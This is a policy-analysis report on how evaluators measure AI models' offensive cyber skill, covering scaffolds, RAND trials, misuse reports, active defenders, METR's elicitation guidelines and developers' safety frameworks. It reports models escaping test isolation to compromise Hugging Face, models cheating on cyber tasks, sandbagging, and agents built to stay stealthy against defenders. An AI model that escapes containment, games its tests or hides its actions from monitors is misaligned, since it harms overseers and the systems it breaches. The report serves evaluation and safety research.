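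The zeros overstate what a real company could achieve. On the larger network, the defenders set firewalls to reject all traffic by default, which made every server unreachable, and a business can't do that to its website. Defending just one machine did little. The attacker still captured 4 of 6 flags on the small network, partly by using an identical flaw on a neighbouring web server, and 18 to 21 of 30 on the large one. In a more realistic enterprise exercise, the defender started 30 minutes early and had administrator passwords for every machine. It slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier pace and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%.

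Some tests of defended systems measure difficulty rather than the penalty for failed attempts. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that none of seven leading models could get past its defences. CyberPersistBench tested newer models, which succeeded on only 5.5% to 13.3% of tasks with built-in security controls, even with three attempts. Those controls, which included checks on software signatures and rules about which programs may run, made the tasks harder but did not necessarily penalise a failed attempt.

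If a company uses a common product, attackers can also get their own copy, develop an exploit in private over hundreds of attempts, and use it once against the real target. They can't copy the company's passwords or the habits of its security staff, so moving through the network afterwards is much harder to rehearse. Criminals who don't care which company they breach can also avoid lockouts by trying each of a thousand companies once.

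### Tools, prompts and model choice on 200 challenges

*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (2026) tested ten models on all 200 NYU CTF challenges and varied parts of the set-up. Moving the agent from Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux, to Kali Linux with over 100 security tools preinstalled raised the solve rate by 9.5 percentage points, or about 19 challenges.

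That is more than the gap between the two best models, Claude 4.5 Opus, which solved 59% of the challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 52%. Across a wider range of models, the choice of model matters far more than the tools. Qwen2.5-32B-Coder solved about 3% of the same challenges in the Princeton-led study, although it used a different agent and was limited to 30 steps. Model scores also partly reflect how well each model works with the agent's tools and its provider's interface, so they don't measure reasoning skill alone.

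Several plausible improvements did not help:

- *Automatic prompting*, in which a model prepares the instructions for the task, often lowered scores when the agent already had good tools.
- *Tips for each category of challenge* often lowered them too.
- *Different models for planning and execution* gave no meaningful benefit. Using one model for both roles consistently worked better than pairing a stronger model with a weaker one.

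The poor results for prompts do not contradict Fan and colleagues' findings. General tips repeat information a strong model probably already has and may push it towards the wrong approach, whereas instructions written after a failure contain facts about the particular target.

The security company depthfirst makes a larger claim for system design. Its *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* reports that the company solved about 53% of CyberGym, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, up from about 28% in other teams' earlier evaluations. The company credits a better environment, infrastructure and agent design, but differences in the model or the test could account for part of the rise. Anthropic later reported 50% for Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, nearly matching depthfirst's result.

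### Can both findings be right?

Cyber tasks can reward extra effort more than other work, but part of the difference comes from what the testers changed rather than the kind of task. METR's comparisons mostly replaced one working scaffold with another and found little change. Chen and colleagues did the same on hacking tasks and also found little change. GLM-5.2 solved 31.5% of the tasks in a plain ReAct loop and 32.5% in Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 42.4% to 44.8% in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 40.4% to 43.7% in Claude Code, but these two higher figures leave out tasks that the commercial agents' safety rules blocked in all three attempts. If the blocked tasks count as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol did 2.5 points worse in Codex and Sonnet 5 gained only 2 points.

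Repeated attempts can also help a lot outside security. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a single answer to a hard geometry problem was right 24% of the time on average. With 16 answers, at least one was right for 69% of the problems. Choosing among them with the study's method gave the right answer for 38%, a usable gain of 14 points. In Fan and colleagues' tests, sixteen plain attempts at hacking tasks scored 8 points higher than one. The models and tasks differ too much to show which field benefits more, but the geometry result shows that repeated attempts can be useful even when the method for choosing among them is imperfect.

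There is also some evidence that effort helps less in security. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite two benchmarks on which reasoning models showed smaller gains in cybersecurity than in mathematics or coding. Both cover defensive work, so they are weak evidence about attacks. None of these studies tested the same changes to the same model on hacking and non-hacking tasks that are equally difficult for it, which would be the most useful comparison.

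Easy checking also helps developers before release because, as *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) pointed out, it makes CTFs suitable for training as well as testing. This may be why gains on CTFs after release can be small, even though easy checking seems to favour large ones.

A developer can't train a model in advance on the details of a particular target, such as which inputs its filter blocks or which password opens a second machine. CyberEvolver's extra 14 points came partly from collecting such details over several attempts and using them to change the agent. A current model with a budget of 50 million tokens could do some of this within one long attempt, so others might improve on the score from a release test with that budget by much less than 14 points.

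## Whether real users and attackers obtain the gains seen in tests

Specialists working in laboratories produced most of the gains described so far, on systems that nobody was defending. These gains matter less if few attackers can reproduce them, or if they disappear when someone is monitoring the network.

### RAND's trial and its rerun

The most direct evidence on ordinary users comes from *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial that RAND, an American research institute, ran at AISI's request. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks that make up a complete attack. Half of them could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

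Access to AI made little measurable difference. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant. A trial of this size could easily miss a moderate benefit. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, so the margin of error on the difference in their completion rates could be as large as 22 points.

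The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, so AI seems to have helped them more with starting than with finishing. Half of the people with AI met safeguard refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they intervened only when a process hung.

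Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That is plausible, but no novices took part in the rerun. The researchers who ran it already knew the challenges and could tell when a process had hung. One model also saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had left on the target. An attacker starting from scratch might need somewhat more of both.

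### The missing test

Better elicitation may not explain all of the difference between the two studies, in which the chatbots barely helped and the agent solved everything. RAND changed the model and the scaffold together, and it also took most of the work away from the human.

| | People using a chatbot | Claude Code with little human help |
|---|---|---|
| Models available in August 2025 | Almost nobody completed the harder chains | Missing |
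| Sonnet and Opus 4.6 | Missing | Solved every challenge |

The most useful missing result, at the top right, is how Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7 perform in Claude Code. RAND could test them with the same prompts and spending limits, several attempts per challenge, and a fresh copy of the target each time. If these older models solved most of the challenges, that would show the trial had missed a lot of skill they already had. If they failed, the newer weights would explain most of the change.

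It would be worth running the old models in both the August 2025 and 2026 versions of Claude Code. Anthropic was already selling Claude Code when the trial began, so anything the old models could do in the 2025 version belongs to the elicitation gap. Any further improvement in the 2026 version would come from new methods. Testing a second scaffold would also help, because results can vary with the scaffold. Wiz, a cloud security company, scores each pairing of model and scaffold separately in its *Cyber Model Arena* ranking.

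Run as agents, the old models would probably have solved some of the harder challenges, but not all. An agent can try a command, read the error and try again hundreds of times, while a novice with a chatbot has to copy each command across and may give up. But AISI measured a time horizon of only 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is slightly newer than any model in the trial. This suggests that the newer weights mattered a lot, even though AISI used a small token budget.

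### How much the user's own skill matters

Security contests give some idea of who benefits from AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analyses 2,299 messages that contestants sent to an AI assistant. Many teams had planned to work alongside it, but under time pressure they handed it entire tasks. This worked better for experts, who gave it more technical detail and wrote better prompts.

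A larger comparison points the same way. In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran a contest with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* advertises a solve rate 3.2 times higher for the teams with AI. Among teams that had completed a challenge, the solve rate was only 70% higher with AI, so much of the larger gap probably comes from teams without AI that tried something once and left. Elite teams worked 4.1 times faster with AI, against 1.4 times across all teams, and IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports weaker results for less-skilled teams. The teams chose whether to use AI, so these ratios don't show how much it would help a typical team.

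In RAND's trial, by contrast, the novices seemed to gain more than the technical participants. The two results may be compatible. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026), a small case study, found that the agent program CAI made it easier for a novice to begin by providing an overview and some structure. A beginner can benefit a lot from that and still not know what to do when the agent gets stuck, which is when an expert's advice helps most.

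If so, the user's skill should matter less as agents get stuck less often. RAND's rerun suggests this has begun. Attackers also don't need to build the agent themselves. In Palisade's first contest, someone who spent 17 hours adapting existing agents tied with a team that spent about 500 hours.

### What developers have seen

AI developers can observe some attackers because the attackers use their services. Anthropic described the misuse of agents in August 2025. In November 2025, it reported an espionage campaign, probably state-sponsored, that had broken into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that the attackers had built a scaffold around Claude Code that let it carry out many stages of the operation by itself.

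The campaign happened at around the same time as RAND's trial, in which people with chatbots could hardly finish the harder exercises. It is therefore the best real-world sign that 2025 models could do much more than the trial showed. But the campaign's operators were probably far more skilled than RAND's participants, so the scaffold can't explain all of the difference.

Guru and colleagues also studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on the threat its user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Better elicitation is only one possible cause, because new models came out over the same period and Anthropic's detection may have improved. The scores measure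 how worrying an account's activity was, not how often its attacks succeeded.

About 80% of these users had Claude Code, but their risk scores were no higher than those of people who used only the chatbot or the programming interface. Guru and colleagues nevertheless expect scaffolding to become what separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest, though so far their argument rests heavily on the November 2025 campaign. The finding and the prediction can both be true if the benefit comes from what attackers build around Claude Code and not from Claude Code itself. Most of the users did not use the models for the hardest things the models could do. For example, only 54 of the 832 had the model help them move from one machine to another inside a network, a skill that cyber ranges test at length.

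The November campaign's methods then spread quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes them in use by every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. Free agent programs now reproduce much of the same scaffolding. In one case, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In general, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. An advanced scaffold thus spread from one well-resourced group to ordinary criminals in at most nine months, which is fast enough to matter for a one-year forecast.

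None of this shows that an older model did more than expected from its release test. To show that, a developer would have to identify the exact version an attacker used, find a release test of the same kind of task, and judge whether the model or the attacker did the difficult part. Anthropic's overview of the 2026 cases names only the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families, each of which includes several versions.

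The reports are also a skewed sample. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, which makes the typical attacker look more capable than they are. But the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic’s first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic sees only how its own models are used, and that the most capable attackers may use others to avoid being watched.

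### The rise in attacks since September 2026

Government agencies can see attacks made with any model if the victims report them. In late September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) said that nobody had seen a rise in attacks to match that summer's record number of software patches. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which warned of a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI.

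*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes the rise largely to hacking agents that anyone can obtain. Developers built these agents for authorised security testing, but attackers run them on cheap open models or on closed models accessed through illegal resellers. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of these agents.

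The NCSC calls this an uplift in capability, but it also says that the weaknesses are not new and that the tools give a typical attacker no new ability. The agents search more thoroughly than people do, work faster and cost little to run, so many attackers can now do cheaply what skilled ones could already do. That would matter for a capability threshold based on the number of ordinary attacks, but it is little evidence of whether models have reached one like OpenAI's "Critical" level, which is about unknown flaws and new kinds of attack. When the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" on 1 December, it was referring to the Astra models' success on AISI's hardest range, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains.

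The rise since September is therefore good evidence that ordinary attackers now use agent programs, but much weaker evidence that a given model's skill improved after release. Stronger open models had appeared a few months earlier, so here too attackers may have changed the model and the scaffold at the same time.

Even an agent that gets into a system may not achieve what the attacker wanted. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in which an AI agent repaired its own code in 31 seconds and carried on. But the model may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, and the agent encrypted the victim's data in a way that did not allow recovery. If the address was invented, the criminals could not have collected any money, even though a capture-the-flag (CTF) test would have scored the break-in as a success.

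### How active defenders change the gain

Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluators now need to add active defenders to their tests. Such tests are expensive, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Defenders can greatly reduce what an agent achieves, as they did in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. But how much they reduce the gain from better elicitation depends on the source of that gain.

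Suppose that defenders notice each action with a probability of 3% and that one detection ends the attack. An agent then has a 40% chance of completing 30 actions unnoticed, because 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40. If it would succeed in 30% of undefended attempts, it succeeds in about 12% of defended ones. Now consider two improvements:

- A larger token budget raises undefended success to 60%, but the agent takes 120 actions. Its chance of staying unnoticed falls to under 3%, and it succeeds in less than 2% of defended attempts.
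- A better scaffold leaves undefended success at 30%, but the agent needs only 15 actions. It stays unnoticed 63% of the time and succeeds in 19% of defended attempts.

Tests on an undefended range would show skill doubling in the first case and staying the same in the second, although only the second makes the agent more dangerous to a defended company. Real agents can stop early when they succeed, so the loss from a larger budget would usually be smaller than this. Active defenders should still reduce the gains from trying more things, but gains from wasting fewer actions should persist or even grow.

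The attacks the NCSC sees are still noisy and easy to detect, but it warns that future agents may put more emphasis on stealth. One apparently Russian group in Anthropic's 2026 report already used agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild it if they did. Defenders also have AI, but Dave Chismon of the NCSC says they can't yet use it as freely as attackers can, and he expects attacks to grow as a result.

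Most companies are also far easier to attack than a well-defended range, since the NCSC says that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly every attack it has seen. Companies that install patches become harder targets over time, while a benchmark keeps the same flaws. A model's benchmark score can therefore rise over a year even as the same model can break into fewer real systems.

### Bans, prices and shared programs

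A company that serves a closed model can refuse requests, screen for attacks and close accounts. Every American frontier provider in Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) now restricts autonomous attacks with measures like these. They probably reduce what attackers get from the newest models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, although it can only report what it detects.

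Bans are less effective against attackers who use someone else's account. One attacker in Anthropic's report used a stolen access key for about three weeks. Bans also can't stop attackers from using open-weight models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government institute formerly called US AISI, agrees with AISI that this open-weight model roughly matches Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models in RAND's rerun. Keeping attackers away from Opus 4.6 could therefore have denied them that level of skill for only about four months.

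Price is not much of an obstacle either. One cyber range attempt with 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder. An attacker could make roughly 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, but this saves money only if the cost per success is also lower. AISI did not tune its tests for the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

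Attackers' gains also depend on how many people try to improve the model's performance. A release test usually relies on one team's scaffold, while hundreds of groups may try their own after release. Most will do worse than the evaluators, but if the best group publishes its scaffold, the others can download it. Evaluators of an open-weight model should therefore expect attackers to get about as much skill from it as the best public scaffold can draw out, even if a typical attacker could never have built that scaffold.

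## How evaluators and safety policies allow for later gains

In March 2024, METR published guidelines to help evaluators estimate, without doing all the elicitation work themselves, how much skill others could draw out of a model. METR proposes that the evaluator make a moderate effort at elicitation, then read the records of the remaining failures and work out which ones someone else could easily fix.

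### METR's guidelines

The evaluator starts with basic elicitation, which means training the model at least until it follows instructions, uses tools and acts as an agent, and then running it in the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, run commands and see their output, and keep track of tasks too long for its memory. If the model or scaffold has several versions, the evaluator uses the one that scores highest.

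Next, the evaluator sorts the remaining failures into three classes:

- *Spurious failures* have an easy fix that works on almost any task. Examples are refusals, a bug that cuts off the instructions, and a model that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left.
- *Real failures* have no obvious fix. For example, the model might reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- *Trade-offs* have an easy fix for one kind of task, but the fix may cause trouble on another. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but if it checks less it may make more mistakes elsewhere.

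According to METR, a failure is more likely to be spurious if an attentive person with no specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, and if the model keeps erring in the same direction. For example, a sentence in the prompt might fix a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are, but the problem is probably real if the model sometimes underestimates the difficulty and sometimes overestimates it.

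The evaluator does most of this work on a *development set* of tasks and keeps a separate *test set* for the final score. They fix every spurious failure on the development set and try to fix the others. They can stop once they have dealt with all the major types of failure or, if new types keep appearing, once they have dealt with the five most important.

On the test set, the evaluator still corrects spurious failures by fixing the fault and rerunning the task, patching the mistake and letting the model continue, or counting the attempt as a success. Real failures still count as failures. The evaluator can either treat trade-off failures as spurious, or try to fix them only on the development set and accept any that remain on the test set.

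Keeping the development and test sets separate guards against fixes that work only on tasks the evaluator has seen. METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a sign of this problem. Palisade could not make that comparison on InterCode-CTF because it improved its agent on the same tasks it used for its reported results.

The evaluator ends with a report that explains every failed run and makes two declarations. The first is that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. This is a fairly low standard, because they only have to state that no known approach would predictably give a large improvement. METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that works within a week. The second declaration is that any safety margin they calculated is sufficient, meaning that the skill they project after more elicitation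 or time will not fall far short of the model's true skill.

METR suggests checking the first declaration afterwards by asking another team to improve the score, for example through an elicitation bounty, and the second by comparing the projection with later measurements. If Meta's team had made the first declaration about GPT-4 Turbo's buffer overflow score in April 2024, Project Naptime would have refuted it within two months, using debuggers and other methods that already existed.

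METR called its recommendations informed guesses. It said it had not yet carried out a full evaluation in this way, or tested whether the three classes are natural groups and whether failures in each class respond to further work as expected.

Later developments suggest that what counts as a "real" failure changes over time. One of METR's examples was the difficulty of compressing everything a model needs on a long task into its limited memory, which context compaction has since eased. METR also counted a missing fact about one task as a real failure, because no general addition to the prompt would supply it. But CyberEvolver gained about 14 points partly by collecting such facts from its own failed attempts. An evaluator who followed the guidelines exactly would have left these failures uncorrected, so the safety margin would have had to cover them.

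### Correcting a score of 40

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 test tasks, and the evaluator judges that 15 of the 60 failures are spurious. Counting those 15 as successes gives a corrected score of 55.

Counting all 15 as successes may overstate the model's skill, because an attempt that ended in a refusal might have failed anyway for another reason. If the evaluator removes the causes of the spurious failures and reruns the 15 tasks, fewer of them may succeed. The model solved 40 of the 85 tasks without a spurious failure, or 47%. At that rate, it would solve about 7 of the 15, for a score of 47 instead of 55. METR's guidelines allow either approach, so two evaluators could follow them with the same model and get scores 8 points apart.

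A few points can matter a lot once the evaluator converts the score into a time horizon. The example evaluation protocol that METR (2024) published with the guidelines does this with seven levels of difficulty. The easiest level contains tasks that take a skilled human 1 to 4 minutes, and each further level covers times four times as long, up to 64 to 256 hours. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds up the seven averages to get a number L. The horizon in hours is then

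H = 4^L / 60.

This is an older measure than the 50% and 80% horizons that METR and AISI now use. If the 100 tasks are spread evenly over the seven levels, L is seven times the overall success rate, which gives these results:

| Treatment of the 15 spurious failures | Tasks solved | L | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as failures | 40 | 2.80 | 49 minutes |
| Fixed and rerun | 47 | 3.29 | 1.6 hours |
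| Counted as successes | 55 | 3.85 | 3.5 hours |

The correction multiplies the horizon by two to four without any improvement to the model. It also raises the horizon above one hour, the only limit for which METR's protocol gave a number.

The result therefore depends heavily on who sorts the failures. A developer who wants a low score could call all 15 failures real, and one with a poor understanding of the tasks might do so by accident. METR's safeguard is that a third party can read the transcripts and check whether each remaining failure has an acceptable explanation. METR acknowledges in *Resources*, its overview page for this material, that the work is labour-intensive and that sorting mistakes can push the estimate too low or too high. The workload has since grown, as running one model on AISI's CTFs produces 355 transcripts, many far too long to read closely. Evaluators would probably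 need other models to do much of the sorting.

The guidelines are stricter about removing successes. An evaluator who suspects that a model memorised a solution needs specific evidence, such as long passages copied word for word, before excluding the task. They may change and rerun a task with a suspicious success only if the code contains a clear bug or a new human trial shows that the task has become much easier. These rules make it harder to lower a score on purpose. But Kouremetis found that models often cheat on cyber tasks, so an evaluator who corrects failures carefully but rarely corrects successes could now report a score that is far too high.

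### The margin in METR's protocol

Correcting spurious failures mainly addresses the elicitation gap on release day. It doesn't account for methods people will invent later, or for how much more computing attackers will be able to afford. METR accounts for those with an adjustment to the model's score. The developer measures the model, converts the result into a score, and raises the score to allow for further elicitation and other changes before comparing it with the thresholds.

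The size of the adjustment should depend on the decision. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights, for example, has to allow for the fine-tuning that others might do. The protocol gives a rough idea of the size by citing METR's own GPT-4 experiment, in which better scaffolds added 8 points, with a wide margin of error. The protocol does not prescribe a number of points or a multiple of the horizon. METR had no overall mapping from scores to protective measures that it felt able to defend.

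METR instead offered the one-hour limit. If a model's time horizon is below an hour, METR thought it unlikely that holding the weights, using the model internally, deploying it or scaling it up as much as fourfold would create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. This leaves a very large margin, because the worst outcomes would require much longer tasks. But the limit concerns autonomous AI in general rather than hacking, and frontier models now exceed it. By late 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes.

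The protocol also has a rule for chance variation. An evaluator who wants to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold should keep running the tasks until the whole confidence interval lies below it, or else treat the model as above it. More runs narrow this interval but don't correct for a bad scaffold, so an evaluator could become very confident in a score that understates the model's ability.

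METR's rule on computing has held up better. It sets the minimum spend on computing for each attempt at twice the cost of the human labour the task would need, although the evaluator can stop early if the model is obviously unlikely to succeed. For The Last Ones, which takes an expert 20 hours at an assumed $100 an hour, the minimum would be $4,000 per attempt, about 47 times the $85 that AISI spent on an attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. In 2024, METR saw little point in spending far more than a human would cost. Models now make better use of large budgets, so a test that followed the rule would be far more demanding than AISI's.

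METR considered a month of elicitation work by a team at the developer to be moderately good evidence that nobody else would get huge gains without a large effort. It cautioned that the team may have missed a simple trick, and that general progress with agents may later make the same gains easy to get. Spending more time on elicitation before release reduces only the first of these risks.

### Anthropic's retreat from a fixed buffer

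The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, called for a 6× safety buffer so that tests would give warning well before further scaling took a model past a threshold. It also set aside 1% of compute for elicitation.

Anthropic did not fully follow these rules. Its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists the problems it found after the first year. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Tests in one domain were not designed to establish the 6× buffer, because Anthropic had no method that could predict it with confidence, so it relied on rough predictions. One round of tests finished three days late because the teams wanted more time for elicitation. Anthropic judged that the risk from these problems was minimal, and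 changed the rules.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | 1% of compute | Match the efforts expected of attackers | No specific rule |
| Buffer below a threshold | 6× | Informal estimate of later gains | No number |
| Time between assessments | 3 months | 6 months of improvements after training, or 4× effective compute | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months |

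The 2024 rules had some advantages over the original ones. A company that has to match its attackers' efforts must try harder as attackers improve, whereas 1% of compute might be far too much for one test and too little for another. The timing rule also counted better scaffolds and light further training as reasons to test again, even without a new model. But outsiders can't easily check an informal estimate. Anthropic said it relied on one because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say exactly how large the buffer should be.

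Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further in this direction. It says Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it asks developers for a strong overall argument that the risk is low. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It has none for hacking, so a jump in a model's cyber skill does not by itself trigger anything under the policy.

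The regular Risk Reports could still reveal gains made after release. They cover every model Anthropic offers to the public, including older ones, along with the tests and other evidence about each model's skill, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to rerun old tests with new scaffolds. It requires an extra analysis between reports when the company releases a significantly more capable model, but not when somebody finds a much better way to use an existing one.

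A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next may follow six months later. If a new method appears just after the first report's cut-off date, Anthropic might not have to address it in a report for about seven months. The scaffolding methods behind the espionage campaign of November 2025 took at most nine months to spread to ordinary criminals. Anthropic can respond sooner, and it regularly closes accounts, but its published schedule allows a delay only slightly shorter than that.

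Anthropic keeps its models on its own servers, and the policy treats outside access to the weights mainly as theft. For its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could cause catastrophic harm with stolen or modified weights. This is a high standard, because a thief can fine-tune the model and remove its refusals. The policy has no equivalent recommendation for hacking.

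### OpenAI and the "cannot rule out" standard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking capability, "High" and the more severe "Critical". A model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI must then put strong safeguards in place before releasing it. At Critical, the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

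The framework's stated aim is to measure the full extent of a model's skill, during development and before deployment. The Critical definition also includes the term "tool-augmented model", so OpenAI can't clear a model just because it fails without a scaffold. Frequent releases make thorough tests difficult, so OpenAI proposes combining quicker, repeatable tests with occasional deeper ones that check their results.

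OpenAI comes closest to setting a safety margin in its discussion of *sandbagging*, in which a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. It proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or using a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without it. OpenAI gives no formula or number for the bound, and sandbagging is a different problem from a poor scaffold. METR suggested a way to test whether an evaluation can recover skill hidden by sandbagging. The evaluator trains a model to act less capable unless it is given a password, then checks whether the full evaluation procedure brings its score back up.

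OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how a company can allow for uncertainty without a fixed margin. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber skill in the unreleased model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, *Path to Astra* reported that further evidence and evaluations had led OpenAI to conclude that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

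The caution in the first assessment was therefore justified, and OpenAI had 25 days' warning. The case doesn't show how much of the change came from elicitation, since the later evaluations may have covered new tasks or a newer version of the model.

A fixed margin rewards weak elicitation, while a "cannot rule out" standard discourages it. Suppose a company adds 10 points to every score and triggers safeguards at 60. Thorough testers who find that a model solves 52 of 100 tasks will report 62 and trigger the safeguards. Careless testers who find that the same model solves only 45 will report 55 and avoid them. If the company must instead show that the model could not reach 60, careless testing makes that harder, because it reveals less about what the model could do with better elicitation.

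The weakness is that someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to rule a level out. A company under commercial pressure may accept weak evidence, and the judgment becomes harder as models approach a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling the threshold out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore decided to publish a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, regardless of where the threshold lay. This is sensible because the precaution no longer depends on getting an uncertain measurement exactly right.

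Thorough elicitation can also be dangerous itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards in which models escaped isolation and compromised Hugging Face's systems.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, although the September assessment of Astra still used the framework's thresholds. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are full, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation. OpenAI was still working on a framework for safety cases. A safety case could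 include an explicit argument about later gains, which a reviewer could then challenge.

Laws are starting to affect these documents too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company's practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks including cyber offence. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks.

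### When retesting can replace a forecast

The Redwood Research essay on when elicitation can bound risk gives a theoretical basis for moving from fixed buffers to regular reassessment. A developer who wants an upper limit on what attackers could do with a model can have a red team play the attackers. If the team is at least as capable as the real attackers, its best result is an upper limit on theirs. In the essay's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less capable.

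This comparison works only while conditions stay the same. Over a year, thousands of researchers may publish better scaffolds and training methods, and no red team can do all of that work in advance. But when a new method appears, the red team can read the same publications as the terrorists and repeat its tests, so it stays ahead of them.

Redwood Research concludes that developers can forecast improvements and monitor them. To monitor them, a developer treats a long deployment as a series of short ones and tests again at the start of each. The margin then has to cover only the gains that might appear before the next test and while the developer responds. A company that retests every three months therefore needs a smaller margin than one that retests every year.

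The argument is less reassuring about attackers who don't rely on published work. An intelligence service may have more skilled people than the red team and keep its scaffold secret. A developer that hosts its own model has some protection because it can study how customers use the model. Anthropic learned about the scaffold behind the espionage campaign this way. But attackers can spread their work over many accounts or develop their methods on another company's model first, so the developer may not see a new method until it is already in use.

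Most importantly, the argument assumes that the model stays secure on the developer's servers. If the developer has published the weights and monitoring later shows that a new scaffold has doubled the model's skill, the developer can't undo the release. The finding might still help defenders prepare and make the developer more careful with its next model.

A developer that publishes a model's weights must rely entirely on its forecast of later gains, and the margin must cover every gain over the period in which attackers would still want to use the model. That period is long, but it probably ends once a stronger open model is available, because further improvements to the old one then add little to what attackers can do. This argument is reasonable for any single release, but it becomes circular if every developer relies on it, since each could excuse its own model by pointing to the next.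 Anthropic's policy requires explicit approval from its board and a separate oversight trust when comparisons with other companies' models play a major part in a decision to go ahead. A similar check would make sense for a developer about to publish weights.

A developer could also keep a model on its own servers for several months before publishing its weights. Users would try many scaffolds, and the developer could measure the resulting gains instead of forecasting them, while it could still decide not to publish. This would reveal much less about gains from fine-tuning, which outsiders can do freely only once they have the weights, so a cautious developer would have to try fine-tuning itself before publishing.

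## How large a safety margin the evidence supports

A safety margin measured in percentage points works badly near either end of the scale. METR's better scaffolds raised a GPT-4 agent's success rate from 30% to 38%. If an evaluator therefore added 8 points to every score, a model at 1% would go to 9%, nine times as many solved tasks, and a model at 95% would go to an impossible 103%. Log-odds, time horizon, months of progress and compute-equivalent gain all avoid this problem, though each has other problems.

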